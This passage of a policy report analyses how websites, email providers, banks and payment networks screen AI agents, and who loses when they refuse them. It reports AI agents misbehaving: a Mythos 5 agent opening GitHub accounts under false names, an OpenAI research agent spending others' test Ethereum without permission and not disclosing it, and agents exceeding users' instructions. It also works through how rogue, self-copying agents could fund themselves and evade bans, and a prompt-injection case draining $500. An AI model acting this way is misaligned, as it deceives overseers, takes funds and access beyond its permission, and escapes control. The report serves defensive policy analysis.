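More recently, a Mythos 5 agent used two GitHub accounts under false names. GitHub accounts are free and require no identity documents, so this is evidence that a recent model can create false identities on such services, at least with its safeguards switched off.

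### Which prices AI can lower

Better AI can do little to make web accounts cheaper. Suppose opening an account requires a CAPTCHA solution, which costs a tenth of a cent, and an American phone verification, which costs 26 cents. A model that solved every CAPTCHA for free would cut the total by less than half a percent. Most of the rest is the cost of getting a phone number that a platform will accept. That cost depends on the price of SIM cards and the laws on selling them, not on how good AI models are, and governments and websites can raise it.

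Documents are much more vulnerable, because a convincing forgery used to take skill and a model may soon produce one for cents. Checks that rely on a photograph of a document will probably lose value faster than banks can replace them. In-person checks and checks against official records should remain more reliable, but they take honest customers more time and exclude people without papers.

AI could also affect the other side of the break-even rule by raising what each account earns. The University of Cambridge notes that bots can now adapt their messages to sound more human. If that raised an account's earnings from 5 cents to 10 cents a day, a website would have to ban the 30-cent account within three days instead of six to keep it from making a profit. For ordinary web accounts, higher earnings seem a more serious threat than cheaper identities, though nobody appears to have measured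 the effect.

### Rogue agents and criminals as buyers

A rogue agent can probably buy phone verifications on much the same terms as a criminal, since the sellers do little to check who their customers are. In 2010, one CAPTCHA-solving service tried to keep Westerners out by requiring customers to type the Russian prime minister's name in Cyrillic, a test any current model could pass.

A rogue agent may have much higher running costs than a criminal, who can send spam with a simple program on a cheap computer. The agent may need powerful hardware just to keep running. Suppose an account costs 26 cents, earns 5 cents a day and lasts six days. The profit is 4 cents, or two thirds of a cent a day. A criminal whose computer costs $1 a day can cover that with 150 accounts. A rogue agent that rents a machine for $50 a day needs 7,500, which would cost it $1,950 before it earned anything. If the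 website banned accounts after five days, each account would lose a cent, and the agent couldn't cover its rent by buying more of them.

The agent would have to pay for its copies out of the same profit, so faster bans could lower *b*, the rate at which rogue agents copy themselves. This works only on agents that have to fund themselves. An agent running on hijacked household devices pays no rent for computers, one with a supporter who funds it does not need to make a profit, and one that steals customers' logins does not need to buy accounts.

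The difference between criminals and rogue agents is greater at a bank. A criminal can show his own face and perhaps a genuine passport, though the police could use them to trace him. A rogue agent can't be sent to prison, but it has no face or passport, so it has to forge documents or find a person willing to take the risk. That person could demand more money, keep whatever arrives in the account or go to the police. Identity checks at banks therefore look like a bigger obstacle to rogue agents than phone checks at shops. But one willing helper could open an account that hundreds of copies of an agent share, and the bank would see a single customer with genuine papers.

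## What closing email against spam did to small senders

For decades, email providers have kept email usable without asking senders for identity documents, even though sender identities are easy to create and discard. Anyone can still set up a mail server, but whether other servers accept its messages depends largely on its reputation, and some small senders have found that a clean record isn't enough to get their mail accepted.

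### Open relays, blocklists and content filters

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982 and originally had no way to check who was sending. Until the late 1990s, many mail servers were also open relays by default, which meant they forwarded messages from anyone to anyone (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, *Not that Simple*, 2022). A spammer could give a stranger's server one message and a long list of addresses, and the server would send the message to all of them.

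Administrators closed their relays and began sharing blocklists of internet addresses that have sent spam. A receiving server checks each address that connects to it and can refuse a listed one before reading the message. This takes very little computing power, but it can also block senders who have sent no spam, because several senders may share an address and some lists cover whole ranges of neighbouring addresses.

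Content filters examine the message itself. A Bayesian filter uses mail that people have already sorted to estimate how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. If half of all mail is spam, and the word "refinance" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages, then about 98% of messages with that word are spam. The filter combines the evidence from many words, so a mortgage broker's letter can still get through if the rest of it looks ordinary.

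Another technique, greylisting, returns a temporary error the first time an unfamiliar server tries to deliver mail. Legitimate servers usually try again after several minutes, but many spammers' programs don't. In Holzbauer and colleagues' tests, greylisting cut spam by roughly half without affecting regular delivery. It passes Spence's test of a useful signal, at least until spammers learn to retry, because a short wait barely burdens an honest sender.

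### The three sender checks

SMTP lets a scammer write the railway's address in the "From" line of an email, but three later standards prevent this.

With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks that the message came from one of them. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key published under the domain. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner specify how to handle messages that fail.

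DMARC closes a gap in SPF that a reader described in a 2005 discussion of *Spammers Most Likely Users Of E-Mail Authentication (TechWeb)* (2005). SPF checks the return address that servers use for undeliverable mail, which recipients don't normally see, so a scammer could pass SPF with his own domain while showing recipients the railway's.

The IETF published a new version of DMARC in May 2026 and moved it onto its standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Receiving servers still decide what to do with the result of a DMARC check.

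### Why spammers passed the checks

None of the three checks shows whether a message is spam. A scammer who registers a domain such as railway-refunds.example can publish an SPF list, sign his messages and pass all three.

Spammers adopted SPF early. *Spam Spotlight on Reputation* (Callaghan, 2004) reported in September 2004 on findings from two security companies. MX Logic found that 10% of spam came with SPF records. CipherTrust found 38% more spam than legitimate mail among messages with such records, so about 58% of those messages were spam. Few senders of any kind used SPF at the time. LinuxSecurity (2004) reported that only about 5% of some two million messages CipherTrust examined came from domains with a valid record for SPF or a newer rival, and described the excess of spam among them as slight.

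Jeff Rife, a member of a mailing list about mail filtering, asked in *OT but interesting hopefully* (2004) why anyone should bother with SPF. He argued that when a message passed and its domain wasn't on a blocklist, the server still had to scan the content as before. Another reader in the 2005 discussion thought it was great that spammers had to be honest about where their spam came from, because that would make filter lists more effective.

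Authentication did little filtering by itself, but it let receiving servers attach a reputation to a domain name, which is fairer than judging senders by a shared internet address. Google's *Email sender guidelines* explain that spam reports from users can lower a domain's reputation. Gmail also limits how much mail it accepts from each domain and each internet address. A domain that reaches its own limit may not affect the others at its address, but when a shared address reaches its limit, every domain using it has to stop sending.

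A new domain has no reputation, so Google advises new senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly. A newsletter that started at 100 messages a day and grew by 20% a week would take 22 weeks to reach 5,000 a day. A spammer who loses a domain faces the same wait with a new one, unless he can use someone else's reputation.

*Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery* (Li, Lu and colleagues) describes attackers who did this from about January 2024. They sent forged messages through Microsoft's mail servers to a service that handled the impersonated companies' outgoing mail. The service trusted Microsoft's addresses, so it sent the forgeries on as if they were the companies' own. This is the email version of Cloudflare's transitive trust problem. The campaign averaged 3 million phishing emails a day.

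### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders in 2024. Since 1 February of that year, anyone sending email to personal Gmail accounts has needed either SPF or DKIM, plus an encrypted connection and correct address records. Senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day need SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and their marketing emails must let people unsubscribe with one click.

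Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Since June 2024, Google has withheld help with delivery problems from bulk senders above 0.3% until they stay below that rate for seven days in a row. Anyone who meets the definition of a bulk sender once remains one permanently.

In November 2025 Google stepped up enforcement and warned that it would reject more of the messages that broke its rules, some temporarily and some permanently. The requirements had not changed (Spam Resource, *Google warns*, 2025).

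A percentage limit on spam complaints is harder on small senders. Someone who sends 5,000 messages can get 14 complaints and stay under 0.3%, but a club that emails 300 members exceeds the limit if one of them marks the message as spam. The harshest published consequences apply only to bulk senders, though a high complaint rate can still send the club's next newsletter to spam folders.

Many senders also complied with the rules only minimally. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC record in July 2026. Only 46.9% of them had a policy to quarantine or reject all messages that failed DMARC checks. The most common record, identical across 58,064 domains, had a policy of taking no action. Google accepts such records. A rule that agents must carry some form of authorisation could similarly produce many authorisations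 that set no limits.

### Fewer places to host a mailbox

While providers tightened these checks, more organisations handed their email to a few large companies. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) followed 93,538 popular domains for four years. The share using the five largest companies rose from 40.1% to 49.0%. More than a quarter of the domains that gave up their own servers moved to Google or Microsoft.

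| Measurement | Google and Microsoft together | Own mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, popular domains, 2017 | 34.1% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, same domains, 2021 | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, top million domains, July 2026 | 38.6% | 22.4% |

The two studies use different methods, so the last row does not mean that people went back to running their own servers. Berezin relies on the name a domain gives for its mail server. Liu and colleagues show that this name can be misleading. For example, gsipartners.com listed a server under its own name, but the machine that answered belonged to Google. They also checked how each server identified itself and what security certificate it presented. By Berezin's method, 44.6% of domains had their own server in 2016, so both studies found a steep fall.

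Email hosting is less concentrated among less popular domains. Of the 30.3 million domains counted in DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026*, 12.0% used Google, 9.6% used Microsoft, and about 4.5% used GoDaddy, which resells Microsoft's service. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) found that a domestic company was the largest mail host for domains in each of five European countries. However, the top five hosts' combined share was growing in all five countries, and ranged from 29.1% in Slovakia to 70.1% in Estonia.

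None of these studies measures how much spam filtering contributed to the concentration. A company may move to Google or Microsoft because it wants shared calendars or no longer wants to pay someone to look after a server. Filtering probably added to the pressure to move, partly by making a mail server harder to run. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 481 technical documents on email standards in 2021, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier.

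### Running one's own mail server

Carlos Fenollosa ran his own mail server from 1999 until September 2022. In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (2022), he explains that many servers refused mail from home internet connections. Moving to a rented server didn't solve the problem. He set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, got full marks from a testing site, and joined Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders. He says nobody had sent spam from his address for ten years. Large providers still blocked his messages or deleted them without telling him, and he eventually moved to one of those providers.

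He blames blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, because one sender's spam can get everyone in the range blocked. He also lists legitimate mail that ended up in his spam folder, including medical appointments and withdrawal alerts from his bank.

Sean Kamath, who runs two small servers for his family, describes similar trouble in a comment on Berezin's article. Google usually marks his mail as spam, and Hotmail tells him he is on a blocklist. Berezin replies that Microsoft does remove small senders from its list when its request form works, but that sometimes senders get no answer.

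These are the experiences of two skilled and persistent people, so they can't show how common the problem is. Silent deletion also makes it hard to measure from outside, since neither the sender nor the recipient learns that a message has disappeared. But the two cases show that a sender can pass every published check and still not get mail delivered, with no explanation and no reliable way to appeal.

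### How far the comparison with agents holds

Email is good evidence that an open network can screen strangers without knowing their legal identities. Gmail requires senders to configure their domains properly and keep spam complaints low, which a blogger writing under a false name can do. Most people barely noticed the new checks because their email providers handled the setup. The burden fell on people who ran their own mail servers. Their closest equivalents among agent users are people who run open models at home.

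But mistakes cost much less in email. Suppose a filter stops 99% of 1,000 abusive attempts. If they are spam messages that each waste a cent's worth of someone's time, the ten that get through cost 10 cents. If they are purchases with stolen cards at $200 each, the ten cost $2,000. Email also has the spam folder, where a person can find a message that the filter misjudged. A railway could similarly hold a suspicious order until the customer confirms it, but it could not safely complete the payment and correct a mistake later.

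Content filtering would also work less well on agents than on email. A mail server has the whole message before it delivers anything, and a large provider can compare it with mail to millions of other people, who report the spam that gets through. A website receives an agent's visit one request at a time. A rogue agent's order for a train ticket may be identical to an honest agent's, and the railway may not learn for weeks that the card was stolen. Even Cloudflare has no equivalent of the spam button for every visit. Content filters would be more useful where agents send messages or submit code, because the harm there is in the text.

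Mail providers also have a stronger reason than some retailers to correct their mistakes. Gmail's users want their bank's messages and will complain if they go missing. A retailer that earns money from advertising may be content to lose agents, including honest ones, so email is probably an overly optimistic precedent for agents.

The early history of SPF suggests that rogue agents would adopt Web Bot Auth if a valid signature were enough to get them admitted. As in email, signatures would be useful mainly for keeping a record of each operator. They could also help websites avoid the worst practice in email filtering, which is to block everyone who shares an abuser's address.

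Fenollosa proposes bans that start at ten minutes and lengthen with each offence to a day, a week and then a month. Under the proposal, legitimate senders could also prove themselves by paying a fee or doing some paperwork. Lengthening bans seem sensible for agents that only read pages, because one mistake wouldn't shut out a small operator for good. They are less suitable for agents that make purchases, which can do damage before the first ban. An appeals process would help small operators in both cases, but it would need staff, and rogue agents could also file appeals during an outbreak.

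## Whether payment networks would drop AI agents as banks drop risky customers

Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers, including those who have done nothing wrong, because checking them and paying for the few who turn out badly costs more than the bank earns from the class. This is called de-risking. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Treasury Publishes Study on De-Risking* says the US Treasury defines it as indiscriminately ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of managing each customer's risk. If banks and card networks treated AI agents this way, a traveller's agent could still look up train times but could not buy her a ticket.

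### Dropping 1,000 accounts to avoid one

Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts that agents run for their owners. Each account earns the bank $40 a year and costs $25 to monitor. One in a thousand causes a $30,000 loss, through fraud, legal bills and perhaps a fine. The bank earns $40,000, spends $25,000 on monitoring and loses $30,000, for a net loss of $15,000. It can't tell in advance which account will cause the loss, so it closes all 1,000.

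Fairly small changes would reverse the result:

| Change | Bank's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| None | −$15,000 |
| Monitoring costs $5 an account | $5,000 |
| A spending limit cuts the loss to $10,000 | $5,000 |
| One account in 3,000 goes wrong | $5,000 |
| The bank raises fees to earn $60 an account, and everyone stays | $5,000 |
| The bank raises fees to earn $60 an account, and 200 honest customers leave | −$2,000 |

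The last row is the lemons problem again, since a thief who expects to take $30,000 won't leave over a $20 fee.

Monitoring a small account costs about as much as monitoring a large one. A customer who earned the bank $400 would be worth keeping at the same level of risk, so de-risking falls mainly on small customers. The bank also has no reason to consider those customers' losses. If losing an account causes each honest customer $100 worth of trouble, 999 people lose almost $100,000 in total to save the bank $15,000.

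Real monitoring is expensive, and most alerts don't lead to a report. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, cites a survey of large banks, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or about one report for every 25 alerts. Banks have good reason to be overcautious, because, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) points out, regulators have never penalised anyone for filing too many reports. Even thorough checks may not protect a bank, because some government examiners have trouble judging whether a bank has checked its money-transfer customers properly, according to *Bank Secrecy Act*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

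### Who lost their accounts

De-risking became a major issue in the United States after the September 2001 attacks and the Patriot Act. Thomson Reuters reports that banks first dropped embassies, money-transfer businesses and charities. More recently, they have also cut back correspondent banking, in which one bank holds accounts for foreign banks so their customers can send and receive money across borders. When a US bank ends such a relationship, everyone who uses the foreign bank may lose a payment route, and people in some regions can no longer receive money from relatives in America.

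The Treasury published a strategy on de-risking in April 2023. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Treasury found that de-risking mainly affected small and medium-sized money-transfer businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that sent few payments through their US correspondents. All three groups send money across borders, and terrorists or people under sanctions have used each of them. In a speech that May, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) warned that de-risking also blocks humanitarian aid and disaster relief.

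A firm that loses its account can usually look for another bank, but Somali-American money-transfer firms couldn't because nearly all banks reached the same conclusion about them. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* calls this arguably a more serious problem than the one the strategy addresses, and recommends that the government find ways to share the risk with banks. In the example above, the bank would break even if the government covered half of the $30,000 loss. Agents could face a similar general refusal in an outbreak, since banks would all see the same news and make similar calculations.

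The evidence on crime is more limited. ICBA, a trade group for small banks, reports in *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023) that the Treasury found de-risking pushes financial activity out of the regulated system. Some of the money therefore moved where the authorities see less of it, presumably including any criminal money. This finding does not show whether money laundering or terrorist financing fell overall.

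The law firm Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* argues that the strategy plays down the government's own part in making banks drop customers. If payment networks would likewise drop AI agents largely out of fear of regulators, better technology for identifying agents would solve only part of the problem.

Account closures became a political dispute in 2025, and in August President Trump signed an executive order against closing accounts over customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. The order called for decisions based on each customer's risk, but assessing customers individually is expensive, which leads banks to drop whole groups.

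### Banks and agents in October 2026

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. One of his reasons was that rogue agents might operate in large numbers, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a large company citing rogue agents as a reason to refuse legitimate ones, though Dimon was describing a risk and not an attack on the bank.

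Other banks announced restrictions within a week. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions through its website and app, and that Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents such as Meta's Muse. Wells Fargo's new terms, effective from 24 November, let customers use agents "at your own risk". IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Bank of America has also restricted agents and that its chief executive wants a person involved whenever money leaves an account.

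The banks mostly object to agents that log in with a customer's own password. Such an agent has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. Agents can still read balances at JPMorgan and Citigroup through approved services such as Plaid, which connect outside software to bank accounts. Schwab is building connections that will let agents check balances and do research without moving money. Banks would be unlikely to build such connections if they wanted to avoid agents entirely, the way they avoided Somali-American money-transfer firms.

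There is limited evidence that agents have misbehaved inside accounts. Axios reported that some appeared to exceed their users' instructions and some had contacted banks' call centres, according to IBTimes UK. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, receives a weekly report showing 10 to 20 blocks for major agents, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. Schwab loses very little by refusing agents at that volume.

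Banks also have a commercial motive. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move people's money from current accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, National Law Review reports. An agent that moved $10,000 from 0.1% to 3.3% would earn its owner another $320 a year, largely at the bank's expense. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts customers' cash needs and moves their money to earn more interest. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described agents as largely an extension of the competition banks already face for deposits and from financial technology firms, according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*.

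It is therefore hard to tell whether banks object to agents because of the risk or out of self-interest, as it was with the retailers that blocked agents. A bank worried only about security would have no reason to object to an agent that safely moved money to a competitor.

### Who pays for an unauthorised payment

Suppose the traveller gives her agent her bank password to check whether she can afford a ticket, and a malicious web page tricks it into sending $500 to a stranger. Under JPMorgan's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and the bank will treat its instructions as her own. Wells Fargo has similar terms and disclaims any duty to monitor agents. In an earlier dispute over software for financial advisers, Schwab said that sharing a login might void its guarantee against fraud, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers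 to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*.

Wurster asked, "something could go wrong and who's liable?" A bank's terms may not settle that question. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, limits what customers lose when a thief takes money from their accounts. The limit generally does not apply to transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave her login, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The rule was written with people in mind, and regulators have indicated that the law on AI agents' transactions may need clarifying.

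Moving the loss to customers, roughly as Wells Fargo has done, also removes the bank's reason to close accounts. If the customer bears the $30,000 loss, the bank in the example makes $15,000 on its 1,000 accounts. But one customer in a thousand still loses $30,000, and she is much less able to absorb it than the bank. The bank would also have less reason to spend money on catching agents that malfunction.

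National Law Review says banks that change their terms should give customers a workable way to withdraw an agent's permission. Bank staff would need to record which agent a customer had used and be able to replace her login details. Otherwise, she could report a malfunctioning agent and still have to pay for transfers it made the next day.

### Payment systems for agents

Visa and Mastercard have built systems for AI agents, called Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, that use the existing card networks and add ways to recognise an agent. Srinivasan notes that both companies use signed web requests to do this. Agent Pay also gives the agent a token to use instead of the card number. If the agent misbehaves, Mastercard or the bank can cancel the token without cancelling the customer's card or refusing anyone else's agent.

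The signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol are mainly useful in a dispute. If a traveller signs a mandate for a $72 ticket, her signature is evidence that she authorised the purchase. If the agent spends $500 instead, the lack of a signed approval for that amount supports her complaint. The card network's rules and the law still determine who pays.

The x402 protocol works without a card. Suppose the railway sells live data on delays:

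1. The agent requests the data.
2. The railway's server replies with code 402, "Payment Required". The web's technical standard reserved this code in 1997, but nobody standardised its use until x402.
3. The agent pays from a digital wallet.
4. The agent repeats the request, this time with proof of payment. Since December 2025 it has also been able to prove that it controls the wallet, by signing a random message from the railway.
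5. The railway checks the payment on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, and sends the data.

Srinivasan reports that x402 had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025. A site could prefer a persistent wallet that has built up a record of thousands of trouble-free payments. But no bank has to approve the agent, and a rogue agent with money in a wallet can follow all five steps.

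### Why card networks might keep serving agents

Card networks want agents' business more than most banks wanted the business of charities and small money-transfer firms. They earn money on card payments whether a person or an agent places the order, and Srinivasan quotes Visa's prediction that 2025 would be the last year people shopped and checked out alone. Demand may also grow. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports a survey in which 37% of heavy AI users already treated AI as their main tool for managing their finances.

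Tokens and signed mandates could also weaken banks' financial reasons for dropping customers. A spending limit reduces the loss from a bad agent, and a signed request makes monitoring cheaper. In the example, a bank that cut monitoring to $15 and the loss to $20,000 would make $5,000 on the 1,000 accounts. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is working with agent developers on liability rules, which would make losses more predictable. The banks' October restrictions do not stop an agent from paying a shop with a customer's card, so agents could plausibly keep making small card payments but be unable to transfer money directly from bank accounts.

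An outbreak could still overwhelm these protections. If rogue agents became three times as common, the bank with the cheaper monitoring and smaller losses would go from making $5,000 to losing $35,000. Card networks could lower spending limits before refusing agents, but a low enough limit would still block larger purchases such as plane tickets. US regulators are also reconsidering a rule on access to bank data, and their decision could help or hinder agents. The main open questions are who may act as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. Banks would have more reason to give agents access if they could charge for it.

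### What cutting off payments did to spammers

There is good evidence that refusing payments can work against abuse. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how people who advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software by spam got paid. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and placed more than 100 orders. The 76 purchases for which they received transaction details went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume.

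Banks were also much harder to replace than anything else the sellers used. A web domain could cost under $1, and servers were cheap and available on demand. A new merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to set up, and payment companies often held back some of the money in case of problems. Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months and found only one new bank.

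Brand owners began making test purchases to identify sellers' merchant accounts, then complaining to the card networks. Accounts that had been active for some time generally fell out of use within a month of a complaint, according to Krebs on Security (2012). Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the 2011 study, told the site that this approach needed no judge or police officer. The sellers adapted, and by 2016 the companies processing their payments were sharing blacklists to screen out test purchases, according to McCoy (2016).

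A rogue agent that accepts card payments would face the same obstacle. If defenders shut down 20% of rogue agents each day and a merchant account takes five days to open, only about a third of the agents would survive long enough to use one. But copies of an agent could share an account, and an agent that buys goods with stolen cards doesn't need a merchant account.

The spam campaign also differed from de-risking because it targeted individual accounts. Brand owners first bought something, identified the account that received the money, and complained about that account, so honest shops could keep theirs. For AI agents, this supports acting quickly against an account once banks have evidence of abuse. It gives little support to refusing every agent in advance, which is closer to what happened to charities and money-transfer firms.

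### Whether rogue agents would switch to cryptocurrency

Hadfield and colleagues worry that very strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency, and models already have some of the necessary skills. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed to pay a fee on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network but had no funds. It searched 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough test currency, and spent it without permission. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* adds that the model did not disclose this. The currency has no value outside testing, so the incident is evidence that the model was willing to spend someone else's funds, but not that it could steal well-protected money.

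Some of the spam sellers who could no longer accept cards tried Bitcoin, with little success, because their customers were used to paying by card. Rogue agents might not have this problem. If an agent sells data or computing work to other agents through x402, neither side is used to paying by card, and the seller could spend its earnings without using a bank. It would still need a bank, or a person with a bank account, to buy from anyone who accepts only ordinary money.

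The more sellers accept cryptocurrency from agents, the less a bank's refusal to serve agents would hinder rogue ones. For now, a cloud company could treat a new customer who pays only in cryptocurrency as suspicious. If banks refused agents in general, many honest people would fund cryptocurrency wallets for their agents, and such payments would no longer be much of a warning sign.

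## Who loses when only large providers' agents are admitted

A bank or shop that did not want to refuse every agent could admit only agents from the few providers it knew. During an outbreak this would probably be the quickest response, and it would make sense even if small operators were just as careful as large ones. As with bank accounts, checking an operator costs about the same whatever its size, but a small one brings in much less business.

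Suppose the railway spends $1,000 of staff time on each check and, as before, gains $2 from a legitimate visit. The check pays for itself after 500 visits. Its cost works out to one cent a visit for a provider whose agents make 100,000 visits a year, but $5 a visit for a lone developer whose agent makes 200, so the railway would lose money by checking whether that developer is careful. Staff who have time for only ten checks before the weekend will check the ten operators that send the most customers.

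Applying is also harder for small operators. If each application takes half an hour, applying to 1,000 websites takes 500 hours, which is manageable for a large company but not for a hobbyist. A shared allowlist replaces all those applications with one, so it may be a small operator's best chance of admission. But it makes the operator dependent on whoever keeps the list, as many small email senders already depend on Google and Microsoft.

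### Getting onto a list

To join Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, an operator applies online and proves its identity, for instance with a Web Bot Auth signature or a published list of internet addresses. Cloudflare also expects the bot to obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable.

Bot operators told Cloudflare that applying felt like "a black box", according to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*. They could not see whether anyone had read their application or why it had failed. Yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023, and staff could no longer review them all by hand. In August 2026 Cloudflare automated most of the checks and began giving reasons for rejections. This should help small operators, because an automatic check takes Cloudflare little effort even if the bot has few users.

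A minimum traffic requirement would be a much bigger obstacle, because it would exclude almost anyone who runs an agent only for themselves. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, wrote that Cloudflare demanded a minimum volume of traffic and removed bots that became inactive. Cloudflare's requirements of July 2026 mention no minimum.

Laxman says the directory has "hundreds of bots", and a copy indexed in Ecosyste.ms' *cloudflare-bot-directory* (2026) had more than 500 entries in January. Neither source counts agents separately from crawlers. The agents listed there include OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Cloudflare's hosted browser, which its customers' agents can use. Known Agents, an independent directory, lists Manus and agents from Amazon, OpenAI and Google.

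Some companies keep their own lists of approved agents. *The Alexa Exception*, a commentary on shopping agents, says Walmart's gateway admits approved agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse. Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce* reports that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before letting it make payments on its network.

Even large providers' agents can be blocked. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, and *The Alexa Exception* says it has since done so. But large providers can at least negotiate, while a developer with 200 users has little to offer a retailer in return for access. In April, Amazon's chief executive said the company was talking to the makers of shopping agents about an arrangement that worked for everyone, according to The Business Times. Digiday compares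 Walmart's approach to the way retailers sell advertising slots, with the retailer granting access on its own terms.

### An honest newcomer at 555 websites

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, tested how merchants treat an agent they have probably never heard of. On 30 September 2026 they requested the home pages of 555 merchants' sites, once with a simple program and once with an automated browser. Both gave a name and a link to the company behind them, and neither tried to get past a block.

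At 105 of the 555 sites (18.9%), neither program could read the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Some sites didn't respond at all, so not every failure was a refusal. At 76 of the 105 sites, both programs got a challenge, a block page or an error. At 63 of the 555 sites, the server refused the request for robots.txt, so a newcomer could not read the rules it was supposed to follow.

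These odds are worse for an agent that compares prices. If retailers decide independently, a newcomer that visits five of them can read all five home pages only about 18% of the time.

The study did not send a well-known agent to the same sites, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the programs being unknown. The programs also identified themselves only by a line of text that anyone could copy. Signed requests might have worked better.

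In a smaller test of four large merchants, three refused the self-declared programs. An AI assistant could read all three of those sites by operating an ordinary browser, which sent its usual user-agent string, while a person approved each step. Although only three sites were involved, the result suggests that an unknown agent can lose access by being honest about what it is. Some providers have evidently chosen not to identify their agents honestly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 6 of 30 agents explicitly used identities resembling Chrome's, while only 7 published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a website could check.

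### Local models, start-ups and archives

People who run open-weight models on their own machines are in the weakest position, because each is a separate operator with hardly any traffic. They can sign requests, but a website's operator would have no reason to know the key. A start-up has the same problem at first and must also persuade customers to use an agent that many shops refuse, which makes it hard to build the traffic it needs to be admitted. Nemethi argues that new and niche agents start at a disadvantage whenever one company's registry determines which signatures are accepted.

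The best-known archives are at much less risk of being shut out. Cloudflare's examples of verified bots include the Internet Archive, Common Crawl, the Library of Congress and the French national library. Verification doesn't guarantee access, since each site still decides, but it gives these institutions a recognised way to ask. A doctoral student who needs to copy 300 pages over two weeks may finish before anyone approves an application for verification. The merchant study was in much the same position and could not read nearly a fifth of the home pages it set out to measure. Researchers who test for discrimination can't use an allowlist at all, because their tests work only if they look like ordinary visitors.

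### Disabled people and people without papers

For some people, an agent makes it possible to use the web at all. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) examines how a technology expert with low vision used browsers that an AI can operate. It found navigation notably fluid and flexible despite the browsers' limitations, and concluded that such tools could remove barriers for visually impaired people. A study of one expert can't show how well the tools would work for most disabled people, but the benefit is plausible.

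A website that refuses such an agent may send its user to a CAPTCHA instead. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) notes that websites have made CAPTCHAs more complex to keep up with capable agents, which creates barriers for legitimate users. A blind customer could therefore lose the use of her agent and then fail the CAPTCHA. She could avoid this if a large provider's agent met her needs and the site admitted it, but specialised tools with few users are more at risk of being refused. Cloudflare's directory has an accessibility category, but it covers bots that check whether websites are accessible. An agent acting for a disabled person would fall under the general agent category.

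People without identity documents might do better under a provider allowlist than under a rule that every user must prove their identity. If a railway's website admits ChatGPT's agent and OpenAI doesn't ask for a passport, they can use the agent there. But a website that has suffered losses may want to know who is behind each request, and the provider would then have to ask its customers for identification. In countries where the admitted providers don't operate or don't accept local means of payment, people would depend on local start-ups and open models, whose agents are the most likely to be missing from the list. These are inferences, since neither effect seems to have been measured.

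Lee and Becker concede that trust doesn't "carry beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable", which could leave out both groups. They add that small sources of traffic need privacy, and suggest limiting requests without identifying the sender, which anonymous credentials would allow.

### Small websites

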